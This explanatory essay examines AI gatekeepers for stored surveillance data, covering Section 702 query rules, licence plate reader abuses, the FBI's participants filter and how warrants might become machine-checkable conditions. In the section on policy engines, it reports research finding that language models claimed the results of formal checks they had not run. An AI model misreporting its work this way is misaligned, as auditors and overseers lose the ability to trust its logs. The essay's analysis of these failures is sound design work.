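# AI as a Gatekeeper for Government Surveillance Data: Enforcing Access Rules, Keeping Audit Trails and Deciding Whom to Trust

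## Stored surveillance data, the rules for searching it, and what an AI gatekeeper would do

Police forces and intelligence agencies keep large stores of surveillance data, such as licence plate sightings, video, recorded calls and intercepted messages. Much of it concerns people who aren't suspected of anything. Laws and internal policies therefore set access rules, which are conditions for looking a person up, such as a warrant, a permitted purpose or a supervisor's approval. Many systems don't enforce these rules at the moment of the search, so someone with a login can type in a name or a plate number and see the records without meeting the conditions.

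A gatekeeper is a system that every request for the stored data must pass through and that can permit, narrow, refuse or record the request. With an AI gatekeeper, software that can read a warrant, a case file or an officer's explanation, which ordinary access controls cannot do, would make some of these decisions.

### Collecting data and searching it

A roadside camera collects data when it photographs a passing car. An officer may search that data weeks later to find out where the car has been. An AI gatekeeper applies only to the search, so it doesn't reduce how much data the cameras collect.

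The law also often treats collecting data and searching it as separate acts, and American courts disagree about how much protection the search deserves. The best-known example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and incidentally collect some Americans' messages. Several appeals courts have accepted the collection. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes the dispute over the searches. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that each search for an American's messages must be judged separately under the Constitution and might need a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, which approves the programme's procedures, has consistently held that searches need no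 separate scrutiny because the rules on whom to target, what to delete and how to search together protect Americans well enough. The note sides with the FISA Court. On that view, the procedures are what make a warrantless search reasonable, so it matters a great deal whether analysts follow them.

In autumn 2026 a California judge dismissed a suit seeking to require San Jose police to get a warrant before searching data from the city's roughly 500 license plate readers. San José Spotlight's *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* reports that the judge followed an earlier decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets, and did not accept that the number of cameras changes this. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026) argue that the ruling ignores what the Supreme Court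 has said about collecting data on one person over time. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs and plans to appeal. The federal ruling mentioned in their title went the other way.

Whatever the courts decide, somebody has to make sure that people with access to the data follow the rules. Passwords and encryption keep outsiders out, but they don't stop an officer with a valid login from searching for an improper reason. A gatekeeper addresses this problem. By August 2026, authorities had accused at least 50 US officers of misusing license plate readers or charged them with it, and 46 of the cases involved the network of one company, Flock Safety, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). One of the accused was the police chief of a small town in Georgia, who ran the force that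 was supposed to supervise his searches. Search logs contain roughly 600 lookups of plates belonging to his former girlfriend and her daughter, many of them made between midnight and 4 a.m.

### The main stores

Licence plate readers are the simplest case. A camera photographs the plate, software turns it into text, and the system stores the text with the time, place and direction of travel. Police1, a trade publication for officers, says the United States has about 150,000 of these cameras, and the company Flock says over 120,000 are its own. Flock's cameras record 20 billion scans a month. An officer in one city can often search another city's sightings, usually without a warrant and just by stating a police purpose. The officer can also search without a plate number, by describing the type of vehicle and its features.

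Stored surveillance data includes video from body cameras, street cameras and drones, and audio from recorded jail calls. The need for someone to watch or listen to these recordings used to be a crude protection against searches, but it is disappearing. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes commercial tools that search body-camera footage and case files, and experts consulted for the article expect AI to get through hours of footage in minutes. Where labour no longer limits searches, written rules may be the only limit left.

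Intercepted messages are the most sensitive of the four. Under Section 702, American phone, email and cloud companies must hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, puts the number of foreigners affected at hundreds of thousands each year. The National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can search the collected messages. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the statute lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the FISA Court approved in March, and as of 18 November Congress had not settled how to renew the statute.

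### Three access rules

Access rules differ in what they ask, and the differences decide how much of the work a machine could do.

Under Section 702, an analyst who wants to search the raw data must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not overly broad, and record a justification based on facts. Each agency has its own version of this standard, and the NSA and FBI add further conditions. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* notes that both have had trouble complying, especially the FBI. The FISA Court approves the procedures in advance, but analysts apply them without a judge seeing each search. Much of the standard also requires judgement, since no database field can show whether a search term is too broad.

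California law forbids police to share license plate data with federal agencies or agencies in other states unless a California court has issued an order or a warrant. The main reason, according to CalMatters (2025), is that the state loses oversight of the data once it leaves. The city of El Cajon has shared its data anyway and disputes the state's position. The California Attorney General argues in a court filing that the plain meaning of the statute forbids such sharing. The case was still in court in October, according to Coffey (2026) in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*.

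Even a rule this simple can be broken without anyone noticing. CBS News' *Audit shows San Francisco police Flock license plate camera data accessed* reports that a police audit found nearly 300 improper searches over about a year. San Francisco had given access to a Californian intelligence centre, which passed it on to a multi-state information network. The network's analysts then ran searches for outside agencies, and said they had not known of the California law. The searches were for investigations into homicide, child sexual abuse, and trafficking in guns and drugs, and were improper only because of who received the data. The department put them at 0.005% of the total, which implies roughly six million searches, too many to check by hand.

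The European Union's AI Act requires police to seek outside authorisation for some uses of software that identifies people from recorded footage, for instance by running face recognition over last week's street video. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must send a request to a court, or to an administrative authority whose decision binds them, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data connected with the search. They don't need authorisation to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts tied directly to the offence. The Act forbids them to use the software in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

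This duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems that are already in service by the December 2027 date and are not significantly redesigned.

### A request, step by step

Suppose a detective in Fresno is investigating a hit-and-run and wants to know where a certain grey pickup was on two nights. A supervisor has approved a search for those nights. With a full gatekeeper in place, the request would go through seven steps.

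1. Identify the user. The gatekeeper establishes which person is asking, for which agency and on whose behalf. A valid account is not enough, as San Francisco discovered.
2. Read the authority. It fetches the case file and the supervisor's approval itself, so that it need not take the detective's word for them, and works out what they cover: this vehicle, these two nights.
3. Decide. It compares the request with the authority and the access rule. If the detective has asked for a whole month, it can cut the request down to the two nights, refuse it, or send it to a person.
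4. Retrieve. The gatekeeper runs the search. The detective has no direct route to the database.
5. Narrow. The raw result may show other cars, drivers or passers-by. The gatekeeper removes or masks whatever the detective has no authority to see, which surveillance law calls minimisation.
6. Release. It hands over what remains. This might be a list of sightings, or only the answer to a question, such as whether the pickup was near the junction at eleven o'clock.
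7. Record. It writes down who asked, when, under what authority and what came back. This audit trail has to include refusals too. Otherwise a user could try one reason after another and leave no trace of the failed attempts.

The gatekeeper can make a wrongful release, giving out data that the rule forbids, or a wrongful refusal, withholding data that the rule allows. A wrongful refusal can also be dangerous. Police1 reports that officers in Aurora, Colorado, used plate readers to find, in under ten minutes, a stolen car with a 14-month-old child inside. A gatekeeper that spent those ten minutes asking for a better case file would have done real harm.

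So any workable design needs an override that lets a person get the data without the usual check. The EU's 48-hour allowance is a legal version of one, and it makes the engineering harder than the seven steps suggest, because a single yes or no at step three isn't enough. If police can search first and the authority can refuse two days later, the gatekeeper has to keep a record of what it released, watch for the decision and get the data deleted, including any copies that have since moved into a case file.

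### Fixed rules and judgement

Two quite different kinds of software could make the decision at step three.

A policy engine is conventional software that applies explicit rules to structured facts. It is well suited to California's rule, which it would apply by refusing a request if the agency receiving the data is federal or from another state and the file holds no California court order. The same facts always produce the same answer, and a lawyer can read the rule and check it. But the engine can decide wrongly if the facts it receives are incomplete or false. In San Francisco's case, an engine that checked only the account would have allowed every search, because the account belonged to a Californian intelligence centre with valid access. A compulsory field asking whom the search was for would probably have caught these searches, since the analysts didn't know they were doing anything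 wrong and so, unlike the police chief in Georgia, had no motive to lie.

A language-model judge handles rules that are hard to write as conditions. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives the rule and the request in words and assesses whether the request satisfies the rule. It could read an analyst's justification and judge whether the search terms reach further than the facts support, or whether a face search is strictly necessary for investigating the offence, as the EU text requires. However, its decisions are harder to inspect. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* calls the "black box" description of machine learning exaggerated, but grants that people commonly cannot explain an individual determination by such a model. A detective whose request has failed will want that explanation, and so will a court that later reviews a search. The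 model also reads text that the requester wrote, so a dishonest requester could word it to mislead the model.

The engine can settle whatever follows from structured facts, the model can assess what is left, and a person can decide the doubtful cases. A mistake by the model then could not override a plain prohibition such as California's.

### Three jobs for AI, and how far each has got

The least ambitious job for an AI gatekeeper is reviewing the logs after a search. Police already use software for this. Flock's Audit Assistance flags odd search patterns for an administrator. It was voluntary until August 2026, when about a third of the company's 7,000 police agencies had it switched on, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Flock is making it compulsory by the end of the year. Such reviews can catch offenders and may deter others, but they happen after the searcher has seen the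 data.

Flock is also introducing screening, which checks a request before the search runs. Officers will have to enter a case code before they search, except in emergencies, when they can bypass the requirement. FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails* reports that the system will flag every use of the bypass for review. Local agencies will also be able to open their cameras to outsiders for some kinds of investigation, such as homicide, and close them for others, such as immigration enforcement. As described, a policy engine could do this with little need for modern AI. The software can check that a code is present or that a category is on the list, but that doesn't show whether the officer has told the truth. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* reports that it was unclear from the announcement what would stop an officer from entering a false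 reason.

In full mediation, the AI handles all seven steps, including reading the legal authority, running the search and giving the officer only what the rule permits. This is best understood as a design, though several of its parts are already in use separately. The software company Mark43 sells police a tool that summarises case information for investigators and keeps audit logs of what the AI does, and The Spokesman-Review reports that dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating its AI features. The CIA has a classified system that processes Section 702 data as it arrives and returns results only when an analyst submits a query. Neither description includes the AI making a decision about legal authority before it retrieves anything, which full mediation would require.

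Section 702 data also presents a legal obstacle. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reads the FISA Court's approvals of automated processing, at the NSA in 2023 and the CIA in 2024, as in effect requiring a human analyst to start and justify each query. A gatekeeper that ran only the searches an analyst had requested and justified would seem to comply, but one that generated its own follow-up searches might not. The justification has to exist before anyone opens the data, and according to the note, current AI systems probably could not supply one without first looking at protected information. Much then depends on which machine operations count as queries, which is already disputed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the FISA Court has criticised agencies for using filter tools to pull up Americans'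 messages without logging the activity as queries.

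## When does a machine's reading count as a search?

A gatekeeper has to read far more than it releases. To tell the Fresno detective where one grey pickup was on two nights, it may have to read the sightings of every vehicle that passed the same cameras. If each of those readings counts as a search, the gatekeeper needs authority for all of them before it starts. If none does, it can read all the stored data without permission or a record, and the access rules apply only to what it releases.

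The agencies that hold Section 702 data have run software over it for years, so the FISA Court has had to take a position on whether that counts as a search. Its rulings bind only those agencies, but the same question would arise if police used an AI gatekeeper.

### What the FISA Court counts as a query

Under the statute, a query is the use of one or more terms to retrieve Americans' communications, or data about those communications, from what the agencies have stored under Section 702. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the duties that come with a query about an American, none of which apply to an operation that isn't a query. An FBI agent must first write down specific facts suggesting that the search will turn up foreign intelligence, and must get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer unless someone's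 life or safety may be at stake. The FBI records the search term, and the Justice Department reviews the query afterwards.

In 2023 the NSA asked the court to approve procedures that excluded "processing" from the definition of a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that processing covers whatever makes the raw data intelligible, plus any action a machine starts in order to identify, curate, label or organise it. The exemption doesn't apply when the system shows information to a person, or when it makes "affirmative use" of information for an investigation, for analysis or for prevention, even if no person ever sees it. Congress wrote no such exemption into the statute, and the note concedes that the exemption could let some intelligence analysis happen outside the statutory limits.

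The court approved the procedures anyway. It reasoned that retrieval is the core of a query, and that everything between entering the terms and getting the results is one action. Congress wanted to protect Americans from unreasonable invasions of privacy, and in the court's view privacy is affected only when somebody divulges or uses the information. Data that a machine has sorted and labelled is neither divulged nor used until a later query retrieves it. The court applied this reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from the main pool. Analysts still had to submit a proper query to see anything in the smaller datasets, which were less likely to contain information about Americans. The court even thought that machine processing might improve privacy.

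The court worried that an algorithm could make affirmative use of the data without any human involvement, for example by putting an American on a no-fly list.

The CIA tool that the court approved in 2024 differed slightly, because the CIA's procedures contained no exemption for processing. The court still treated it as similar because it too returns nothing without an analyst's query. According to the note, the tool probably resembles a search engine built on a language model, though this is an educated guess because the government has redacted most of the technical description. Such an engine converts each document into a string of numbers representing its meaning, stores the numbers in an index, and later compares an analyst's question with them.

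On this reasoning, a gatekeeper is processing data when it indexes the store or masks bystanders, but it does much more than that when it reads a message, classifies it as evidence of a crime and alerts a detective who hadn't asked for anything.

Two episodes in the 2025 opinion suggest that the line is harder to maintain in practice. In one, an FBI system had standing alerts that automatically marked stored items, including an alert that marked items as empty to help manage the workload, without anyone needing to read them. But the FBI's deletion software could treat a marked item as one that staff had reviewed, and reviewed items may stay in the system beyond the usual five years. Some of the "empty" items also had content, since an email with no text in its body still has an address and a header. The FBI turned the alert off in October 2024 and cannot tell which markings came from it.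 The court thought a substantial intrusion unlikely, which seems fair. Still, "inert" is too strong a word for labelled data, because a label that no one looked at may have kept people's data past its deletion date.

The other episode concerns an NSA system that searches Section 702 data using identifiers the agency has already targeted under Executive Order 12333, which governs much of its surveillance abroad. Analysts didn't confirm that each query met the legal standard. The government argued that the queries met it as a class, because internal policies limit what the NSA collects under the order, and warned that suspending the automated capability would seriously damage the agency's reporting. The court found that the government hadn't fully supported this argument and asked for more information. This is hard to reconcile with the note's conclusion that a human analyst must in effect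 start and justify each query, because the court questioned a blanket justification for automated queries without ruling it out.

### The FBI's participants filter

The fullest test of the definition came from the "participants filter", a feature that one of the FBI's main systems for this data had from 2014. A 2026 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews surveillance programmes, describes how it worked. After running a normal query, an agent could choose a case file or an account, see a drop-down list of the people who had been in contact with the foreign targets, and open the messages of any one of them. The list also showed how many times each person appeared in the results.

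To an agent, using the filter would have felt like sorting a spreadsheet. In August 2024, during a review of an FBI field office, Justice Department lawyers began to ask whether it counted as a query. They told the FISA Court in February 2025 that it did, because selecting a participant sent a new search to the raw data with that person's account as the search term. An agent who selected an American had therefore run a query about an American, without having to give a written reason or get approval. The filter also kept no record of its use.

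The FBI turned off the filter that month on the department's instructions. Later in 2025 it rebuilt the tool so that each selection registers as a query and brings up the standard prompts. The department judged the new version compliant, the FBI turned it back on, and the department informed the court.

In its defence, the government says that the FBI had not regarded the narrowing as a separate query and that it now records every use. PCLOB says the privacy risk was probably minimal because the filter could show only messages that the first query had already returned, except in rare cases. The Justice Department assessed that if the first query was lawful, most of the filtered ones probably were too, though not necessarily all. Its inspector general reported no information affirmatively showing that agents had used the filter for improper searches about Americans. This is weak evidence,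 because the filter left so little record of its use to examine.

The point about messages the agent already had is better, but it doesn't account for the purpose of the rules on Americans. A query about a foreign target needs a reason that concerns the target. An American who wrote to the target may be one name among hundreds in the results, and the agent may never get to her. Once the agent picks her from a list, the search is about her. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court similarly describes queries about Americans as typically reflecting an interest in a particular person who was never a lawful target of the collection, and as further intruding on that person's privacy. The agent sees the same messages as before, but for a new reason that nobody has checked.

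The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, goes further and accuses the FBI of systematically violating the checks that Congress wrote into law in 2024. It argues that the number of queries about Americans in 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable, and that no one can take the FBI's reported compliance at face value. The claim about the numbers follows directly from the missing records. There is much less evidence that agents abused the filter, and the tool predates the 2018 statutory definition of a query.

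The department's finding also has an odd consequence because it depended on how the system was configured. If the software had only rearranged results already on the agent's screen, the same click would have opened the same messages, but by the department's reasoning it might not have been a query. An agent can't be expected to know whether a click only rearranges existing results.

### The ruling of March 2026

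The FISA Court seems to have dealt with this problem in its renewal ruling of 17 March 2026, where it again objected to filter tools. EPIC, a privacy organisation, sued in November for the opinion's release, but it is still secret, so what follows is second-hand.

The court's central finding was that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person, according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The same article cites WIRED's report that the filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. The Times also reported, based on talking points the administration had sent to Congress, that the agencies must re-engineer the tools to follow the rules for queries about Americans (The American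 Prospect, 2026). The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), which also draws on the Times's reporting, says the restriction covers the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing, and no outcome is public.

The court can find this and still let the programme run because of how the annual review works. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that recertification lets collection continue under approved rules and can also force the agencies to change procedures that fall short.

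It is also unclear how the ruling relates to the filter that the FBI rebuilt in 2025. The Brennan Center, drawing on the press reports, describes a second, similar FBI tool that stayed in use, apparently with the Justice Department's permission. This account is probably right, because a tool without approvals or records doesn't match PCLOB's description of the rebuilt filter. If so, the department shut down one unlogged filter and left a comparable one running.

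As reported, the 2026 reasoning is also broader than the department's 2025 reasoning. It depends on what the analyst ends up seeing, so it would cover a filter that only rearranged results on the screen. The design of a gatekeeper would have to account for this, because the gatekeeper's fifth step, narrowing the results, is technically much the same operation. Masking every vehicle except the pickup isolates the pickup. The authority the gatekeeper read at step two makes this acceptable, because a supervisor has already approved a search for that vehicle.

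Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center wants Congress to settle the question by redefining the word. The definition she suggested to The American Prospect would cover any search made to access or locate information about Americans, wherever the information is and however the searcher retrieves it. That would end arguments about menus and filters. But read literally, it would also cover software that looks for Americans to mask their names. It would therefore need an exception for protective uses, and agencies would then argue about how far the exception goes.

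### Can a machine take away anyone's privacy?

The definitions reflect an older disagreement about what privacy is. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued one side in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a 2005 Washington Post article. Roughly, he argued that you lose privacy when another person learns something about you, and that a computer doesn't learn in that sense because it isn't sentient. On this view, a computer that sifts millions of messages takes no privacy from their writers until it passes a message to an intelligence officer. Posner added that the sifting protects privacy, because it keeps officers from reading most of the material.

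The philosopher Kevin Macnish (2018) defends the opening premise in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*. Suppose you leave your diary in a café and come back to find a stranger holding it, unopened. You lost control of the diary and had good reason to worry, but Macnish concludes that your privacy is intact because the stranger learned nothing about you. On this view, mass collection doesn't reduce anyone's privacy until somebody looks at the data, though it can still be wrong for other reasons, such as the fear it causes or the abuse it invites.

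Opponents reject that premise. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. If that is right, privacy is already lost, because the stranger now decides whether the diary stays shut. Others would say you lose privacy once your life is open to inspection, whether or not anyone inspects it. The campaign group Restore the Fourth takes a legal position close to this. Its *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) proposes that each time a language model under government contract ingests an American's communications, the law should count both a query and a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

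The control view puts the loss too early. If a driver loses control when the camera stores the plate, looking the plate up later takes little more control away. Yet the Georgia police chief's roughly 600 lookups affected the two women in a way that storing their plates had not. Restore the Fourth's rule would also come close to banning gatekeepers, because the software would need a justification for reading each message, even if it read the message only to withhold it.

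The weakest part of Posner's argument is its treatment of the computer. Even if a computer learns nothing, a person can be harmed without anybody learning anything, as in the no-fly example. In 2005 it was natural to assume that software would pass messages to an officer, who would judge them. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that language models can combine thousands of documents and interpret slang and allusion. If a model also judges the messages, much of what people feared from the officer has already happened before the officer sees anything.

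Accepting Posner's premise also creates a problem for the government. US courts have often held that people who hand information to a third party, such as a bank or phone company, can no longer expect it to stay private. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, argued in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that this rule shouldn't apply when only a company's machines handle the information, as when email passes through a provider's servers, because no person has received it. An official who says that a government computer can read people's messages without searching them would find it hard to explain why people lose their expectation of privacy when a company's computer handles the same messages.

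*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* tries to revise the Posner view to account for the no-fly case. The note's test is whether an automated system makes protected information observable. While information stays inside the system, nobody can observe it and it has no effect. When it leaves, as a search result or as a name added to a no-fly list, the law should examine whether the search was reasonable. Observability is only the threshold for that inquiry and doesn't itself make a search unreasonable.

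This view fits the FISA Court's decisions well and gives engineers a boundary they can build around, but it has some real weaknesses. The note draws on the law professor Orin Kerr, who also ties the legality of a digital search to the moment when a human can observe the results. Kerr, however, leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because the models are opaque. The note responds that we can ignore what happens inside the model and watch what comes out. This works when the output is a message, because an auditor can compare it with the authority for the search. But if the output is a conclusion that the model drew from ten thousand messages, the auditor can't easily tell whose information left the system.

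The test also gives little guidance on what should happen once information does leave. At present the ordinary querying rules apply, and the extra protections for Americans apply only when the search term identifies an American. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks a model who is organising a protest. The model can name someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", even though the analyst hasn't typed anyone's name or address. The information is plainly observable, so the test works, but the extra protections that ought to follow don't apply.

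### Four cases

Suppose a city has an AI go through all its street video and write a searchable description of each scene. No one has learned anything about anyone, so on Posner's view no one has lost privacy, and the FISA Court would presumably call it processing. On the control view, everyone in the footage is worse off, because finding them no longer requires watching hours of dull video. Both views seem to me to overlook the choice of what to describe. An index of who attended which demonstration, unlike an index of vehicle colours, already contains most of what an investigation would look for, and an officer could later search it by date without entering anyone's name. Indexing shouldn't need a warrant for each frame, but somebody with authority should approve the list of things the AI may label before it starts.

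If a detective asks whether a particular woman's car passed a clinic last week, the detective learns something about her even when the answer is "no match", and even Posner would have to count that as a search. The FBI also counts queries that return nothing. PCLOB reports that in 2024 the FBI ran 16 searches for evidence of crime using foreigners' identifiers, and counted all 16 as queries although none returned any raw Section 702 data. The FBI now also requires agents to justify the search itself when they look for an American. From 2021, agents had to write a justification only before opening the contents of any messages, and could run the search and look at data about the messages without one. Since September 2023, they have had to write the justification before searching, whatever the search finds. PCLOB thinks this has probably cut the number of unjustified queries, because agents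 have to consider the standard before they act.

The case is different when a camera checks every passing car against a list of stolen vehicles and reports nothing. Nobody asked about the drivers or knows that they passed. A supporter of the control view would still object to the check. A rule governing the list would be more useful than one governing the check, since each plate on the list represents an ongoing inquiry about someone.

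Under both views, a yes-or-no answer means that a search has taken place, because the detective now knows whether the pickup was near the junction at eleven. For Posner the search extends only to that fact, while under the control view it extends to everything the machine read to find it. The statute covers retrieving communications or data about them, and an agency might claim that the word "yes" is neither. But under the NSA's own procedures, processing stops when the system presents information for human inspection, which leaves little room for that claim. The answer's brevity is also a weak defense. The Supreme Court has accepted sniffs by drug dogs on the ground that a dog reveals only the presence of drugs, but a plate reader that answers yes or no can reveal a lawful visit to a clinic.

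The hardest case is a single prompt that sets off many searches, as in Flock's OS Investigate, which comes with 45 tools and 69 prewritten prompts. Suppose an assistant like this runs thirty searches in response to one prompt, discards the results of twenty-nine and shows the officer the results of one. On Posner's view, only the search whose results the officer sees matters. An agency could cite the FISA Court's 2023 opinion in support, because it treats everything from the search terms to the results as one action. The Justice Department's finding on the participants filter supports counting all thirty, because it counted each new search that the software sent to the data, whatever the user thought was happening.

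The FBI already has a rule for something similar. A "batch job" lets an agent run many queries in one action under one justification, for example to check fifty phone numbers found on a terrorist's phone. According to PCLOB, each number must meet the standard independently, and if even one fails, all fifty count as violations. Counting every query in a batch can make the totals very large. The FBI ran about 3.2 million queries about Americans in the first half of 2021, nearly all from a few large batch jobs by one user looking for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat. This way of counting also produced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021, but only a few after September 2023, when the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch.

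That remedy works because the lawyer can read the fifty numbers beforehand. A police department could likewise review 69 prewritten prompts. But if the assistant chooses its second search based on the results of its first, the department can't review the later searches in advance. A gatekeeper could treat each search the assistant attempts as a new request and check it against the original authorization. If a supervisor has approved a search for one pickup on two nights, the assistant may search any number of cameras for that pickup on those nights. If it detects a second car following the pickup, it must ask a person before looking up the car's owner.

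## Turning legal permission into a check a machine can apply

Judges write warrants in sentences. Before a gatekeeper can check a search against a warrant or a supervisor's approval, somebody has to break the permission into separate conditions and specify how software can determine whether a request meets each one.

Take a warrant that lets police see the licence plate sightings of one car, from 3 to 5 June, in two districts of a city, to investigate a burglary. Most of it converts easily. The plate, the dates, the districts and the case number each become a field, and the software permits a search only if all the fields fit:

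> plate is the warrant's plate AND start date is 3 June or later AND end date is 5 June or earlier AND every camera is in district A or B AND case number is the warrant's case number

This short rule already contains decisions the judge may never have considered. The end date presumably covers the whole of 5 June, but it would exclude a burglar's drive home at half past midnight on the 6th. A camera on the boundary road could belong to either district. The warrant names a car while the database holds plates, so the rule works only if nobody had swapped them. A clerk would settle such points as they came up, probably without noticing, but a programmer has to settle them in advance.

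The purpose of a search is harder to check. Software can confirm that the case number belongs to a burglary file, but it can't establish that the search relates to the burglary just by comparing fields.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a condition a rule if it depends on facts that people can establish without much argument, such as a date, a place, a named person or a valid order number. They call it a standard if someone has to judge whether it is met, such as whether a search term is "overly broad", a search is "reasonably likely" to find evidence or a situation is an "emergency". Legislators write standards because they can't list every situation beforehand.

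Much of the law that governments apply in bulk consists of rules. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) studied 95 sets of decision rules behind a Dutch government website, where people can find out, for example, whether they must notify the authorities about a planned wind turbine. Experts wrote the sets by hand. Each set contains 66 rules on average, but about 90% of the rules test a single condition.

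Agencies also replace general standards with required form fields. San Diego's plate reader system used to ask officers for a "Reason" in free text. According to a report by the City of San Diego (2025), officers gave appropriate reasons but left out specifics because nothing prompted them for a case number. Since January 2024, the police department has required a case or incident number. CBS News' *San Francisco tightens rules on automated license plate reader cameras* reports that San Francisco announced a similar requirement in September 2026 and cut officers' access to the data from 12 months to 30 days.

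Unlike the 30-day limit, which is itself a rule, the case number is only a proxy for a proper purpose, though it does make careless searches easier to spot.

### Five requests under the burglary warrant

Suppose that detectives on the burglary case send the gatekeeper five requests.

| Request | Field that settles it | Decision | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car, 3 to 5 June, both districts | All fields match | Release | Nowhere, once a person has confirmed the fields |
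| Thirty days of the car's sightings | Dates | Release 3 to 5 June only | Nowhere |
| Cars that travelled with it | Plate | Refuse | Only if police ask a judge for a wider warrant |
| "Cars that behave like it" | Plate | Refuse | In deciding what "behave" means, before anyone could authorise it |
| Emergency search, no warrant | None, as there is no warrant to compare | Limited release and later review, or a person decides | In deciding whether there is an emergency |

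The detective may have a good reason to ask for thirty days, since burglars sometimes visit a street beforehand. The detective can make that argument to the judge, who could issue a warrant covering more days. The gatekeeper should tell the detective that it has cut the request down. Otherwise the detective may conclude that no camera recorded the car during the other 27 days.

"Travelled with it" is vague. It could mean passing one camera within ten seconds of the car, or passing five cameras within a minute of it each time. The software can refuse the query without choosing a definition, because under any of them the answer would reveal plates that the warrant doesn't name. Refusing a query often takes less interpretation than allowing one. If a judge wanted to authorise a search for companions, the judge would have to specify in the warrant how close and how often, and those numbers would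 become new fields.

There are no plate numbers for "cars that behave like it". A language model could interpret the phrase as, say, cars that circle residential streets at night, and run the search. It would then have invented a profile of a burglar and applied it to everyone who drove through the city. A search engine that requires a plate number would reject the search because the detective hasn't identified a car.

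In the emergency request, a detective writes at two in the morning that the burglar has driven off with a child in the back seat. An engine can check little more than whether the detective has ticked the emergency box. A language model can read the message and identify who is in danger, what the danger is and how the sightings would help. The engine can then limit the harm from a mistake by releasing only this car's sightings since the burglary, alerting a supervisor and scheduling a review. Because a wrongful refusal could endanger the child, the model shouldn't have the power to refuse. If the explanation seems inadequate, the request should go to the supervisor on duty. Neither kind of software can tell from the message whether the detective is telling the truth.

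### What each design can guarantee

A policy engine always gives the same answer to the same fields, so persuasive writing will not change an end date. However, the engine can't ensure that the fields are true or that the rule matches the law.

A language-model judge offers no such guarantee. It can sensibly handle an explanation that no programmer foresaw, but it may also fill gaps in the legal text. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Under the strict logical definition they used, a statement follows from a clause if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false, and contradicts the clause if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, the clause leaves the matter open.

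When they relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset by this definition, 89 moved to "open", because the earlier label depended on something the contract didn't say. One clause, for instance, let a company use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. That limits the company to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. People found these judgements difficult too, and the two annotators agreed on 81% of them.

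The models often answered "follows" when they were asked directly about something the text left open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in about 20% of all examples, but in only about 4% when it translated the text into logic and a separate program, called a solver, drew the conclusion. A model may make the same mistake with the request for companion cars, reasoning that a judge who wanted the burglary solved would also want the accomplices found, and treating the warrant as covering them.

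The solver was less accurate overall than Claude reading the logic and giving the answer itself. But Wang and colleagues found that all five models they tested would report the result of a formal check they had not run. In a gatekeeper this would be worse than an ordinary error, because the log would contain what looks like a proof. The engine therefore has to be separate software that actually runs, and the log should record the engine's own output.

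In a hybrid, the model extracts the warrant's terms and the engine decides whether each search is allowed. This prevents a persuasive request from changing the warrant's limits, but only if the model extracts them correctly. If it reads "3 to 5 June" on a poor scan as "3 to 15 June", the engine will enforce the wrong date for every search. Courts could avoid this by issuing warrants with the fields already filled in. Otherwise, a clerk could confirm the extracted fields once, when the warrant arrives, which is far less work than reviewing every search. All searches under that warrant would then use the confirmed values.

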